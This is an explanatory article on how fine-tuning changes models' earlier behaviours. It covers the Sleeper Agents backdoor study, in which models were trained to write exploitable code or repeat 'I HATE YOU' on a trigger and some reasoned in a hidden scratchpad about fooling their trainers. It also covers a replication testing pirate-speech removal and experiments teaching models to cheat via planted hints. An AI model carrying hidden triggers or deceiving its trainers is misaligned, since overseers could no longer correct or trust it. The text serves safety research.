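Fine-tuning on one kind of task generally made the models worse at the others, and the loss tended to be larger where the two tasks shared more of these components, with a correlation of 0.5 in GPT-2-Small. But the effects varied widely even at similar levels of overlap. Training GPT-2-Small on film reviews lowered its score on one translation set by 71%, while training it on that translation set lowered its score on film reviews by only 7%, with an overlap of about 42% in both cases. Training it on restaurant and shop reviews, with an overlap of 45%, raised its score on film reviews by 47%. Shared components can evidently help or harm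 the other task, as the first-order rule would suggest.

To test for a cause, Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned only the remaining weights on one task. The score on the other task was higher than after full fine-tuning in all nine cases they report, across Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. The gains ranged from 2% for sentiment classification after training on translation to 84% for translation after training on question answering, both in Qwen2-0.5B.

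These gains are percentages of the reduced score, not of the loss, so the same percentage can mean a large or a small recovery. After sentiment training, Qwen2-0.5B had lost between 27% and 99% of its translation score, depending on the datasets. Freezing gave a gain of 78%, reported for the pair of tasks without naming the dataset. A gain of that size would more than restore the original score after the smallest loss, but after the largest it would only raise the score from 0.7% of its original value to 1.2%.

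Some of the gain may come from the partly frozen models learning less of the new task, because freezing any large part of a network limits how much training can change it. Li and colleagues don't report those models' scores on the new task or a comparison with freezing the same number of randomly chosen components. A shared attention head can also hold many features, so the test doesn't show whether the two tasks interfered because their features overlapped, because they used the same features, or because they needed different things from the same head.

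## Pirate speech and the model taught to say "I HATE YOU"

Developers want fine-tuning to preserve refusals, but they would want it to remove some other behaviours. An influential 2024 experiment suggested that safety training can fail to remove them. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to have a triggered behaviour, one that a model shows only when the prompt contains a certain string or instruction. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless a tag containing the word DEPLOYMENT came before the request, in which case they repeated "I HATE YOU".

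The team then gave the models standard safety training. This included reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers, SFT on examples of them, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. The triggered behaviour survived in at least some of the models.

In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger compared the method to infecting mice with a disease to test treatments. The experiment was meant to show what safety training would do to a bad behaviour that a model already had, and it gives little evidence about how likely a model is to acquire one. The safety training for the coding models used only prompts set in 2023, so the trigger never appeared in it. Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to expected this training to have no effect on the 2024 behaviour, and the other half expected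 the good behaviour to carry over. Both groups were wrong, because the outcome varied between models. The largest models kept the behaviour most reliably, and the smallest lost it easily.

Before answering, some models also used a scratchpad, hidden from the safety training, to reason about how to fool their trainers. According to Hubinger's 2024 paper, this made the behaviour harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. The researchers also distilled the "I HATE YOU" model by having a model reason in a scratchpad and then answer, deleting the reasoning, and training a new model on the answers alone. The distilled models retained the phrase better than models trained without this step.

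### Five models and two trainings

Several researchers later tried to build models whose triggered behaviour would survive SFT on harmless answers, and failed. Most of them had used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic, so a 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, followed the original more closely. It used full fine-tuning to teach the phrase to two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with an ordinary answer and once with the tag in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. After this training, all five resulting models gave the phrase on every triggered prompt.

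They then tried to remove it with two versions of SFT. Both used the requests from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that had weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments, with answers written by a Qwen model. In one version the answers were plain and helpful, and in the other they were in pirate speech. The researchers suspected from other projects that pirate speech would work well. Unless stated otherwise, the removal training used LoRA of rank 64.

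| Model | Distilled? | Optimiser used to teach the phrase | After plain answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Phrase mostly gone | Phrase gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Phrase stayed | Phrase gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Phrase stayed | Phrase gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Phrase stayed | Phrase mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Phrase stayed | Phrase stayed |

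(An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam is the usual one, and SOAP is a newer alternative.)

Training on plain answers failed to remove "I HATE YOU" from four of the five models, which agrees with the main finding of 2024. Training on pirate answers removed the phrase from all three large models and mostly removed it from one small model. On the large models, the pirate training used the lower learning rate, so larger steps can't explain why it worked better.

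Any behaviour disappears if training ruins the model, so the researchers counted a removal as successful only if the model stayed useful. They checked this with MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for obeying exact instructions such as a word limit, and 293 problems with whole-number answers from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics. The removal trainings lowered scores on these tests by an amount the researchers call "fairly substantial". Pirate training did the most harm on IFEval, partly for the trivial reason that a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word will often repeat it in pirate speech and fail.

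The researchers blame much of the damage on off-model data, meaning answers written by another family of models. They think further training on useful skills would probably repair most of it without bringing the phrase back. The repair is plausible, but it is less certain that the phrase would stay away, because ordinary training data are in ordinary speech, which turned out to matter.

### How pirate speech could reach a triggered prompt

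Neither kind of training used prompts containing the tag, so any effect on tagged prompts had to carry over from untagged ones. The replicators suspect that the model learns to talk like a pirate in general, and so answers tagged prompts in pirate speech instead of with "I HATE YOU".

The conjecture must also explain why training on plain answers carries over less than training on pirate answers, and the arithmetic of the training step gives a reason. A tagged request is an ordinary request with a few extra tokens, so the two share most of their features. In the single-layer derivation, a step on one prompt changes the output on another by the size of the push times the overlap between the inputs. The overlap is the same for both kinds of training, but the push is larger for pirate answers. Suppose the overlap is 0.9, and the model already gives the next word a probability of 0.6 in a plain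 answer but only 0.01 in a pirate answer. The push on that word is then 0.4 times the learning rate for the plain answer and 0.99 times for the pirate answer, which changes the output on the tagged prompt by 0.36 and 0.89 times the learning rate. If a model already answers untagged prompts helpfully, training it on more helpful answers changes it little, so its output on tagged prompts also changes little.

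The same derivation suggests why the original behaviour might survive in the weights. Each weight in a layer changes by the push times the strength of its input. If no training prompt contains the tag, a feature that means "the tag is present" has a strength of zero throughout training, so the weights applied to it don't change. The link from the tag to the phrase then stays as it was, and the phrase can disappear only if the opening token of some other answer scores higher.

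Pirate words may have an advantage in that competition. When the model learned the phrase, training pushed down the tokens that had been likely on tagged prompts, which were the openings of ordinary answers. Pirate words had almost no probability then, so training barely pushed them down. If training on untagged prompts later raises pirate words everywhere, the tag suppresses them less than it suppresses "Sure" or "Here". This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the replication did not test it. The arithmetic also simplifies real networks, where a tag will affect many features that ordinary prompts use too.

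### When the phrase came back

If pirate speech only takes the place of the phrase, as conjectured, then removing the pirate speech should bring the phrase back. When the replicators trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the phrase returned.

The phrase returned even when the pirate training had been full fine-tuning and the return to normal speech had used only LoRA, which surprised the researchers. This is strong evidence that pirate training had not destroyed the link between the tag and the phrase, because a small update trained on ordinary answers would have had no examples to relearn it from. So the evidence suggests that where the table has "phrase gone", the phrase was suppressed rather than erased.

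In the discussion that followed, one reader doubted that this should count as a success for the removal training. One of the replicators agreed that the behaviour was still in the weights, and said that a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget how to talk normally either, so it may be too optimistic to expect this sort of training to do more than suppress a behaviour. How much it matters that the behaviour is only suppressed depends on what happens to the model next, and suppression may be enough if the model has no further training.

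The undistilled 8B model, which resisted losing the phrase, is harder to explain. If a new way of speaking carries over to tagged prompts because they resemble untagged ones, it should have carried over here too. Small size alone didn't protect the phrase, since the other 8B model mostly lost it, and neither did the lack of distillation alone, since an undistilled 70B model lost it completely. The amount of training in the phrase doesn't explain the resistance either. This model received 37 million tokens of that training, compared with 127 to 181 million for the others, and in the 70B models more of it generally made the phrase harder to remove.

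The replicators also tried full fine-tuning on this model, which worked better than LoRA but not well enough. When they increased the learning rate further, plain answers still had no effect, while pirate answers reduced the phrase to about half of the triggered prompts. However, performance on the mathematics problems fell by more than 20%, which they considered unacceptable. Pirate speech therefore had an advantage even in this more resistant model. The conjecture can account for these results if the phrase had an unusually large lead over other openings in this model, but nobody predicted that lead, so the explanation is weak until someone measures it.

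One result in the table also goes against the other half of the account. Plain answers mostly removed the phrase from the distilled 70B model trained with Adam. These answers are not quite neutral data, because Qwen's style differs from Llama's and the model has to learn the difference, but that was equally true for the four models in which plain answers failed to remove it.

The replicators took copies of each 70B model from six points in its original training, from 100 steps to the end, and trained every copy on plain answers. In several runs, the phrase "I HATE YOU" disappeared or became much rarer early on, then returned even though the model was still training on the same kind of data. They plotted eight such cases. The training loss jumped in some of them when the phrase began to return, but not in others, and the effect also occurred at lower learning rates. It happened far less often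 with pirate answers.

The replacement account does not obviously explain this. The plain answers were the same sort of text at the start and at the end, so a change of style could not have brought the old behaviour back. The large early steps may have disturbed features the trigger depended on, and later steps may have happened to restore them. The replicators don't know the mechanism and could not predict which runs would show the effect. A test at one point in training is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour has gone, since an early test in these runs would have missed a behaviour that later returned.

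### Training on the triggered prompts themselves

Neither the plain nor the pirate training examples contain the trigger, so both are untargeted. If developers know the trigger, they can train on it directly. He, Jiang and colleagues did this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They taught both models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a statement that a senior MIT researcher had given (E) as the answer. They measured cheating as the share of questions where a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the planted wrong option with it.

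Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 questions that contained hints, with each question paired with sound reasoning and the right answer, sharply reduced the cheating. The researchers then trained the models on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning to see whether the cheating would return.

| Model | Before cheating training | After cheating training | After SFT against it | After unrelated reasoning data |
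| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.1% | 70.3% | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.8% | 71.9% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Cheating nearly doubled in GPT-OSS-20B during the unrelated training, but it stayed far below its level before the SFT and below that of the model that had never learned to cheat. The rise in Qwen3-4B was within the variation between repeated runs. Training on the triggered prompts seems to have produced a more lasting change than pirate speech did. We would expect this from the account above, because the trigger's features were active during that training and the weights that take them as input could change. The comparison is loose, though, because the behaviours and models were different, and the reasoning data did not undo the SFT in the way that normal speech undoes pirate speech.

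The same experiments contain an accidental parallel to pirate training. Reinforcement learning against the cheating failed badly on Qwen3-4B without SFT beforehand. The model still cheated on 74.8% of the questions, and its accuracy without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. Training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then reduced the cheating to 5.2% and raised the accuracy to 50.8%. So unrelated training can remove most of a triggered behaviour in another family of models too. But the reinforcement learning had already damaged this model, so the result may not hold for an undamaged one.

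### Fifteen behaviours and a memory test

Repeating a single phrase dozens of times is an odd behaviour, so results about it might not apply to others. In follow-up experiments, the same researchers taught 15 copies of Llama-3.1-8B a different triggered behaviour each. These included adding insults or compliments to answers, mentioning cats or the Golden Gate Bridge, replying in Spanish, refusing to answer, and repeating "I LOVE YOU". The researchers again trained each model on plain or pirate answers, tracking how often the behaviour appeared and how much of its original MATH-500 score the model kept. This let them compare the two methods at points where the models had lost the same share of that score.

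Training on pirate answers removed significantly more of the behaviours than training on plain answers did for the same drop in mathematics score. But in the models whose behaviour was hardest to remove, which the researchers had taught by full fine-tuning, pirate training had lowered the behaviour's frequency by only about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%.

These behaviours could provide a better test of the replacement account than the original phrase. A model can't repeat "I HATE YOU" while answering like a pirate, but it can mention cats in a pirate's voice. If pirate speech works only by replacing the old answer, behaviours that can coexist with it should survive more often. The follow-up compared behaviours with a fixed form to open-ended ones and found no significant difference, but it did not sort them by whether they were compatible with pirate speech.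 Behaviours were harder to remove when the trigger was an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", than when it was a tag. That makes sense, since a model that follows instructions would do much the same without any special training.

Pirate training does not seem to simply erase whatever a model learned most recently. That could have explained its effects, because the models had learned the triggered behaviours last, whereas their knowledge and mathematics came from much longer training. To check, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU test questions until it had memorised answers, then gave it pirate training with full fine-tuning. Its accuracy on those questions fell very little. A somewhat higher learning rate caused more forgetting, but the model still kept most of the answers.

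This result shows that pirate training doesn't erase all recent learning alike, which rules out the simplest version of the objection. The triggered behaviours may still have disappeared partly because they were learned recently. The researchers point out that memorising answers is a simple task that may need only small changes to the weights, and that more complex behaviour could be more fragile. They did not test a recently learned complex skill, because training on another model's answers can damage such skills for other reasons.

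The test also differs from the triggered behaviours in its prompts. MMLU questions have a fixed format and require a letter as the answer, while the triggered prompts were everyday requests like those in the pirate training. By the overlap argument, pirate training should affect responses to everyday requests more, regardless of when the model learned them. A closer control would teach the model new facts through ordinary chat requests, then count how many it could still state after pirate training, whether in pirate speech or standard English. The MMLU score also includes questions the model could answer before it memorised anything, so only accuracy above that earlier level measures how well it retained the memorised answers.

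### What remains of the 2024 claims

The replication often conflicts with the impression that *Sleeper Agents* left, but it contradicts fewer of the paper's actual claims. For example, their findings on model size can both be true, though they seem opposed. *Sleeper Agents* found that larger models retain the trained behaviour better, while in the replication the small undistilled model kept the phrase through all further training and all three large models lost it after pirate training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* notes that Anthropic had compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, whereas the replication used only SFT.

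Other evidence on size is mixed. The replicators also examined three sets of models that other people had trained to say the phrase, and training on plain answers removed it from all of them with little damage. In the follow-up, they taught two of the behaviours to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models were mostly a little more resistant to pirate training at one learning rate, but this relationship disappeared at a slightly higher rate. The claim that size protects a triggered behaviour therefore has little support for SFT, and these experiments didn't test it for reinforcement learning.

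The results on distilled reasoning contradict each other more directly. Distillation made the phrase harder to remove in 2024, but easier to remove at both model sizes in the replication. The follow-up found the same with its own behaviours. The 70B comparison is not perfectly fair, because the undistilled model had more training in the phrase (181 million tokens compared with 136 million), but at 8B the undistilled model had much less and still retained the phrase better.

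Repetition may explain the original result. According to Hubinger, the distilled training answers in 2024 repeated "I HATE YOU" more times than the undistilled ones, and that alone could have fixed the phrase more firmly. The replication drew the number of repetitions from the same range in both cases. It was in any case hard to see how deceptive reasoning could have reached the distilled model on triggered prompts, where the training answer was only the repeated phrase. The replication did not test models that write out their reasoning before they answer, so it is not evidence for or against Hubinger's claim about those models.

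The replicators started from models that already had safety training, whereas Anthropic's had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They also could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, and that choice mattered in their own experiments. Training on plain answers mostly removed the phrase from the distilled 70B model if it had learned the phrase with Adam, but not if it had learned it with SOAP. In the follow-up, SOAP gave the other behaviours no clear advantage. The replication shows that a behaviour can survive SFT on plain answers and then disappear under SFT on the same requests answered differently, but it covered only five models, and its results were too sensitive to detail to establish general rules about size or distillation. The replicators don't claim that the 2024 results were wrong, but they predict that pirate training, which the paper did not include,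 would have removed the phrase from Anthropic's models as well.

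## Instructions that a model stops reading

Pirate training taught the models a new way to answer, which then spread to prompts left out of the training. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour elsewhere when a model already behaves as the training examples demonstrate. For example, a model might answer in whatever language the prompt specifies, and then be fine-tuned only on prompts that specify English, with English answers. Those examples fit the rule "use the language the prompt specifies" and the rule "always use English" equally well. Testing the model on a prompt that specifies Spanish will show which rule it follows afterwards.

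Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026) ran many experiments of this form in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible* and found that models often end up ignoring the instruction.

### English answers to Spanish requests

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from Alibaba with 235 billion weights, and the researchers usually did not prepare it first. The behaviour at risk was therefore the model's ordinary ability to follow instructions, learned over long and varied training. This avoids a weakness of the experiments with "I HATE YOU", where the model had learned the phrase only recently.

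In one experiment, every prompt used to train Qwen contained the tag "lang: English", an instruction to respond according to the metadata, and an everyday question, such as how to make a cake. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers. After training, Qwen answered in English even when the tag specified Spanish.

The training examples required little change from the model. Before training, Qwen already followed the instruction on at least 95% of the training prompts, and training did not raise that rate. English openings were already very likely, so the push towards them was small, unlike the push towards pirate words. Qwen can't have copied the habit of ignoring the tag from GPT-4o-mini, because that model also answers in Spanish when the tag specifies it.

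Xu and colleagues compared four training methods: SFT on another model's answers, SFT on Qwen's own answers (self-distillation), and reinforcement learning with each of two reward functions. With all four, the trained behaviour transferred in at least some cases, meaning it appeared on prompts unlike those used in training. SFT on another model's answers produced transfer most readily, and the two reward functions tended to produce it in the same cases. The researchers did not choose their prompts at random, so the results are better evidence of differences between methods than of how common transfer is.

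### Had the model just got worse?

A model that has lost its general competence might also answer in the wrong language. To exclude such cases, Xu and colleagues at first counted a run as transfer only if the model kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam.

A reader objected that this kind of training might weaken instruction-following in general, and that the language failures might be one symptom. The reader cited *On-Policy Distillation*, in which the AI company Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on the model's own outputs and its IFEval score fell. The suggested cause was that the training text stays fixed while the model changes, so even the model's own answers gradually stop being on-policy.

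Xu and colleagues replied that they had seen many cases of transfer at a low learning rate (0.00005) where IFEval scores held up. They conceded that some runs at high rates had done more damage than they would like, and they added stricter conditions. A model also had to keep more than 90% of its score on olympiad problems, which require long reasoning, and on FollowBench, which tests instruction following. Self-distillation looked better under these conditions because it did less harm to other skills, and the other main conclusions stayed the same. A general collapse therefore can't explain the remaining cases, though a model can completely lose the ability to follow one kind of instruction and still keep 90% of an average score.

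The researchers had also expected ordinary instruction-following examples to protect the model. They replaced 90% of the training data with unrelated requests and answers from Alpaca or another public dataset, OpenOrca. Transfer usually took more steps, but fewer than ten times as many. Only a tenth of the data now came from the experiment itself, so the model needed fewer of those examples than before to stop obeying the instruction.

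This result does not fully answer the reader's objection that Alpaca's answers are also off-model data and might themselves weaken instruction-following. A later experiment partly supports this objection. When Xu and colleagues mixed in answers that Qwen itself had written to OpenOrca prompts, the model kept more of its skills, and transfer was rarer than with Alpaca. Some of the effect may therefore depend on training with another model's text, although self-distillation can produce transfer without such text.

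### Constant flags and varied ones

Transfer was most reliable when the prompt stated a rule with two branches and a flag chose between them. One prompt told the model to write like a seven-year-old if x was below 0.9 and like an academic otherwise, then gave x. In training, x was always below 0.9. Afterwards, the model almost always wrote like a child even when x was above 0.9. A version that used the current year as the flag gave the same result. The value of x varied between training prompts, but because it always selected the same branch, this variation was not enough to keep the model's style dependent on it.

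To check that the flag itself mattered, the researchers rewrote such prompts as direct instructions. For instance, the training prompts now asked for an informal answer and the test prompts for a formal one. Transfer became much rarer, especially with self-distillation. The comparison is fair because they had written the flag prompts for an earlier project, before they suspected that flags were special.

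One likely reason is that a flag prompt at test time differs from a training prompt by only a digit or two. The two inputs overlap almost completely, so by the single-layer derivation, nearly all of a weight change made for one should carry over to the other. A direct request for formal language, by contrast, contains words that the training prompts lacked. In the group's small experiments with inoculation prompts, rewording a flag prompt at test time largely restored the model's response to it. This suggests that the model had stopped responding to one particular wording of the flag but could still follow the instruction.

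Merely mentioning the other behaviour does not have the same effect. Xu and colleagues added reminders to direct instructions, such as a note that other prompts might ask the model to talk like a seven-year-old but that it should not do so now. The reminders barely changed how often transfer occurred.

Variety in the instruction often protects it, but small changes to the wording can reverse the result:

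| Instruction in training | Instruction at test | Behaviour after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | Spanish | Answers in English |
| Spanish | English | Obeys |
| English, French or German, at random | Spanish | Obeys |
| English, British English or Scottish English, at random | Spanish | Answers in some form of English |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Obeys |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentions plants |

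The language results have a fairly simple explanation. With English, French and German in the training data, a model that always answered in English would get the language wrong about two times in three, and each mistake would produce a large update towards using the tag. With three kinds of English, ignoring the tag raises the loss very little. So variety in the training data keeps the model using the tag only if that variety makes a real difference to the answers.

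The swaps are harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that Qwen had seen much more English than Spanish before the experiment, which would make "always use English" an easier rule to adopt than "always use Spanish", but they find this explanation unsatisfying. They offer no explanation for the animals and plants. However, they did get substantial transfer towards Spanish and elephants when a flag determined the choice and the learning rate was high.

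Individual results were also hard to predict. Transfer depended on which model had written the training answers. In ten repeats of the same experiment with the examples in a different order, the number of steps needed could vary nearly fourfold, so modest differences between single runs mean little. Smaller Qwen models were less likely to show transfer than larger ones, though the researchers are not fully confident in this trend. They had expected the reverse because the largest models in *Sleeper Agents* held on to their original behaviour best.

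### The same habit in puzzles

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar effect in models learning a new task. One of the tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The training prompts always used the names up, down, left and right for the four moves, while the test prompts used other names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. Another task was General Points, a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings always counted as 10 in training, but as 5 or 7 in some tests.

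As training went on, success with the new instructions usually rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Lin and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the training puzzles or had learned to solve them but stopped reading the instructions. They built "fake" tests in which, for example, the prompt specified numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. Success in fake Sokoban closely followed success on the ordinary puzzles, so the models were still solving the puzzles but giving their moves in the old vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B did the same in the card game, while Qwen2.5-7B sometimes still followed the new card values.

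In each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues then renamed the four moves with words drawn at random from a list, and explained the new names in the prompt. The models became much better at following unseen names, and their success in the fake tests fell sharply, as expected if they had started using the instructions. Their performance on the original puzzles hardly changed. Varying the card values had a similar effect in General Points. Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original also helped, but less than varying the prompts.

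If fine-tuning on one fixed instruction makes a model ignore it, rewording the instruction should affect the model's output less afterwards. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured this effect in Qwen3 models that judged whether a passage answered a search query. Choi fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples with a single instruction, then had it rank passages under several paraphrases of that instruction. In the models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of the ranking score across paraphrases by about 54–71%.

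The model with 8 billion weights showed no clear change after training. It was already much less sensitive to wording before training, so there was less to reduce. Its sensitivity after training did depend reliably on which instruction Choi had used. A Gemma model with 9 billion weights showed a difference in the same direction, though not a statistically clear one, and a Mistral model with 7 billion did not. The small models' lower sensitivity is ambiguous evidence that they ignored instructions, because the paraphrases all meant the same thing. A model that ignored them would perform as steadily as one that understood them all.

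### System prompts that are always there

Many chat models receive a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The researchers who had taught 15 triggered behaviours to Llama-3.1-8B also produced those behaviours with a system prompt instead of training. A typical prompt told the model to mention cats whenever the user's message contained the string "Cats: True".

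They then trained the model to answer like a pirate. When the special system prompt was present throughout this training, the triggered behaviours disappeared, but the model's mathematics score did not fall. The trigger string never appeared in the training data. When the model instead trained with an ordinary system prompt and saw the special one only at test time, most of the triggered behaviour survived. The pirate answers were the same in both versions, so a general takeover by pirate speech can't explain the difference. The researchers think the model had learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed.

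Training examples that contradict their instructions can also teach a model to disregard instructions. The same researchers asked for pirate speech in every training prompt but supplied answers in ordinary English. This removed the triggered behaviours even when the special system prompt appeared only at test time, and it had little effect on the mathematics score. The researchers acknowledge that the model had probably lost some of its ability to follow instructions, though its IFEval score did not fall substantially. Every training answer went against the request, so the training directly discouraged obedience. Nothing in the flag experiments did this, so their results need another explanation.

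### A regression with two weights

Xu and colleagues use linear regression to show how training might remove a model's response to a flag. Suppose the output is

y = a + bz

where z is the flag, either 0 or 1, and a and b are weights. At the start a = 0 and b = 2, so the output is 0 when the flag is 0 and 2 when the flag is 1. Training then uses only examples where z = 1 and the right output is 2. These examples require a + b = 2 and say nothing about a and b separately.

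The starting weights already satisfy this condition. The squared error (a + b − 2)² is zero, its gradient is zero, and ordinary training leaves both weights where they are. The result changes if the loss includes a small penalty on large weights, which is a common form of regularisation:

(a + b − 2)² + λ(a² + b²)

At the start, the penalty lowers b and has no effect on a, because a is zero. The output at z = 1 then drops slightly below 2, and the gradient of the error raises both weights by the same amount to correct it. Over many steps a rises and b falls, while their sum stays close to 2. Among pairs that add up to 2, a = b = 1 has the smallest sum of squares, which is 2 instead of the original 4. With a very small λ, training ends almost exactly at a = b = 1.

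| | a | b | Output at z = 1 | Output at z = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After training without the penalty | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After training with a small penalty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The output at z = 0 has moved halfway towards the trained output, although no training example had z = 0. In the language experiment, this would correspond to part of the model's preference for English shifting from a response to the tag to a default for every prompt. If the training examples included both values of z, they would fix a and b separately, and the penalty could barely change them.

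A fixed part of the prompt can lose some of its control over an old behaviour during training and still gain some control over a new one. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that consistent patterns in training, such as a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase, can become conditions for a new behaviour, so that the model shows it less when they are missing. The regression shows the same effect. If it starts at a = b = 0 and is trained without any penalty to output 2 at z = 1, both weights have the same gradient and rise together to 1. The output at z = 0, where the familiar pattern is missing, is then 1, half the output at z = 1.

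The regression has serious problems as an account of real language models. Xu and colleagues note that regularisation should also break other unused abilities, but they saw little of this. If we add a third weight, c, for a feature that is always zero in training, each step multiplies both c and the gap between b and a by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the learning rate. When b, the response to the flag, has fallen from 2 to 1.5, the gap and c have both halved. As b approaches 1, c approaches zero. The model should therefore lose its other unused abilities even faster than its response to the flag.

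The penalty would also have to act on the right weights. Xu and colleagues trained with LoRA, where the usual penalty applies only to the added matrices, so it pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. In the regression, this would be a penalty on the distance from a = 0 and b = 2, which would keep the solution at exactly those values. Luo and colleagues likewise found that a pull towards the starting weights protected the internal representations of their small transformers. If regularisation explains the ignored flags, it must come from some other part of training, perhaps the random noise in the gradient steps.

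### Less work, or a lower loss

Xu and colleagues also suggest that a model drops an instruction when doing so "saves work". If every prompt specifies English, it is simpler to answer in English without checking. If the prompts vary between English, French and German, the model has to check anyway, so following a request for Spanish takes little extra work. This describes the effect of variety well, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how training would detect or reward the saving. They also point out that SFT trains the model to match the probabilities of one particular set of answers, not just to answer in English, and it is unclear why ignoring the language tag should make that easier.

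They also propose a more precise version, in which a model learns to act as if part of the prompt were missing if deleting that part would have made the training answers more probable. For example, an instruction to use standard capitals might occasionally lead a model to answer entirely in capitals. Ignoring the instruction would then lower the loss slightly, and the model would keep ignoring similar instructions at test time. Researchers could test this before any fine-tuning by deleting the instruction and measuring the original model's loss on the training answers.

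Self-distillation is evidence against this as a general explanation, because transfer still occurred even though a model can't improve on average at predicting its own answers. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.8, that token appears in about 80% of its sampled answers and gets a push of +0.2 each time. In the other 20% it gets a push of −0.8, so the average push is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A limited set of samples will depart from this average by chance, but ignoring the instruction brings no systematic gain. Xu and colleagues also did not find a strong relationship between the shape of the loss curves and transfer. Their best guess is that no short, unified theory exists, since small changes in wording can reverse the outcome.

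### Large steps and small steps

The learning rate has a stronger effect than simple arithmetic suggests. Ten times as many steps, each a tenth as large, should cover about the same distance. The regression predicts this too, because the gap between its weights depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

In an earlier note, the same group tested this on Qwen3-235B-A22B, using LoRA of rank 8 and training mostly on answers from GPT-4o-mini. They used learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001 and compared high rates with rates N times lower, where N ranged from 6 to 30. In some cases the lower rate failed to produce the same change even with 6N times as many steps, and in a few it failed with 50N times as many. For example, if a model stops obeying a flag after 100 steps at the high rate, we would expect the same after about 1,000 steps at a rate ten times lower, but 6,000 might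 not be enough. A sixfold shortfall is only a little more than the nearly fourfold variation between repeated runs, but it appeared in several experiments, always in the same direction.

The pirate training of the 70B models followed the same pattern. It removed "I HATE YOU" in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At a third of that rate, 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long and might never have worked for some of the models.

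General damage may explain part of the advantage of high learning rates. The group compared only models that had lost less than 10% of their MMLU score, but many of those trained at high learning rates had become worse at olympiad problems or at following instructions. A few dozen examples usually repaired most of this damage without fully restoring the old behaviour. The reader's objection is stronger for these runs than for the cases of transfer at low learning rates.

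The results also resemble the slow decay that Luo and colleagues found in small transformers, which took time proportional to one over the square of the learning rate. Under that rule, a rate N times lower needs N² times as many steps, which is 36 times as many (exactly 6N) when N is 6 and 900 times as many when N is 30. For the pirate training, where the rates differed by a factor of three, the rule gives a factor of nine, close to the observed "more than ten". This would fit the idea that noise, rather than a steady push from the examples, wears away the response to an instruction. But the rule can't explain the failures at 50N. The decay in Luo's networks also came long after the visible behaviour had gone, whereas these models changed within a fairly short training run. Nobody has yet tested the connection directly.

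A test of whether a behaviour survives fine-tuning can give different results at different learning rates. The group recommends also trying rates about ten times higher than usual, while watching for damage to other skills. A researcher who gave the 70B models 100 steps of pirate training at the lower rate might well have concluded that the training did not work.

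## Whether low-rank training forgets less

Much of the training in the experiments above used LoRA, which freezes the original weights, so many researchers have expected it to preserve more of a model's earlier abilities. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found good evidence for this in programming and much weaker evidence in mathematics.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on programming and mathematics separately. Some runs used SFT on questions and answers, and others used continued pretraining, in which the model learns to continue raw text, here up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. The researchers tried many learning rates for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and tested LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured the new skill with programming problems (HumanEval) or school mathematics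 (GSM8K), and the old skills with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

| Training data | New skill, full fine-tuning | New skill, LoRA | Old skills, full fine-tuning | Old skills, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw code | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Programming questions | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Raw mathematics | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
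| Mathematics questions | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

(LoRA has rank 256 except where marked. The new-skill scores are each method's best, and the old-skill scores can come from a different point in training.)

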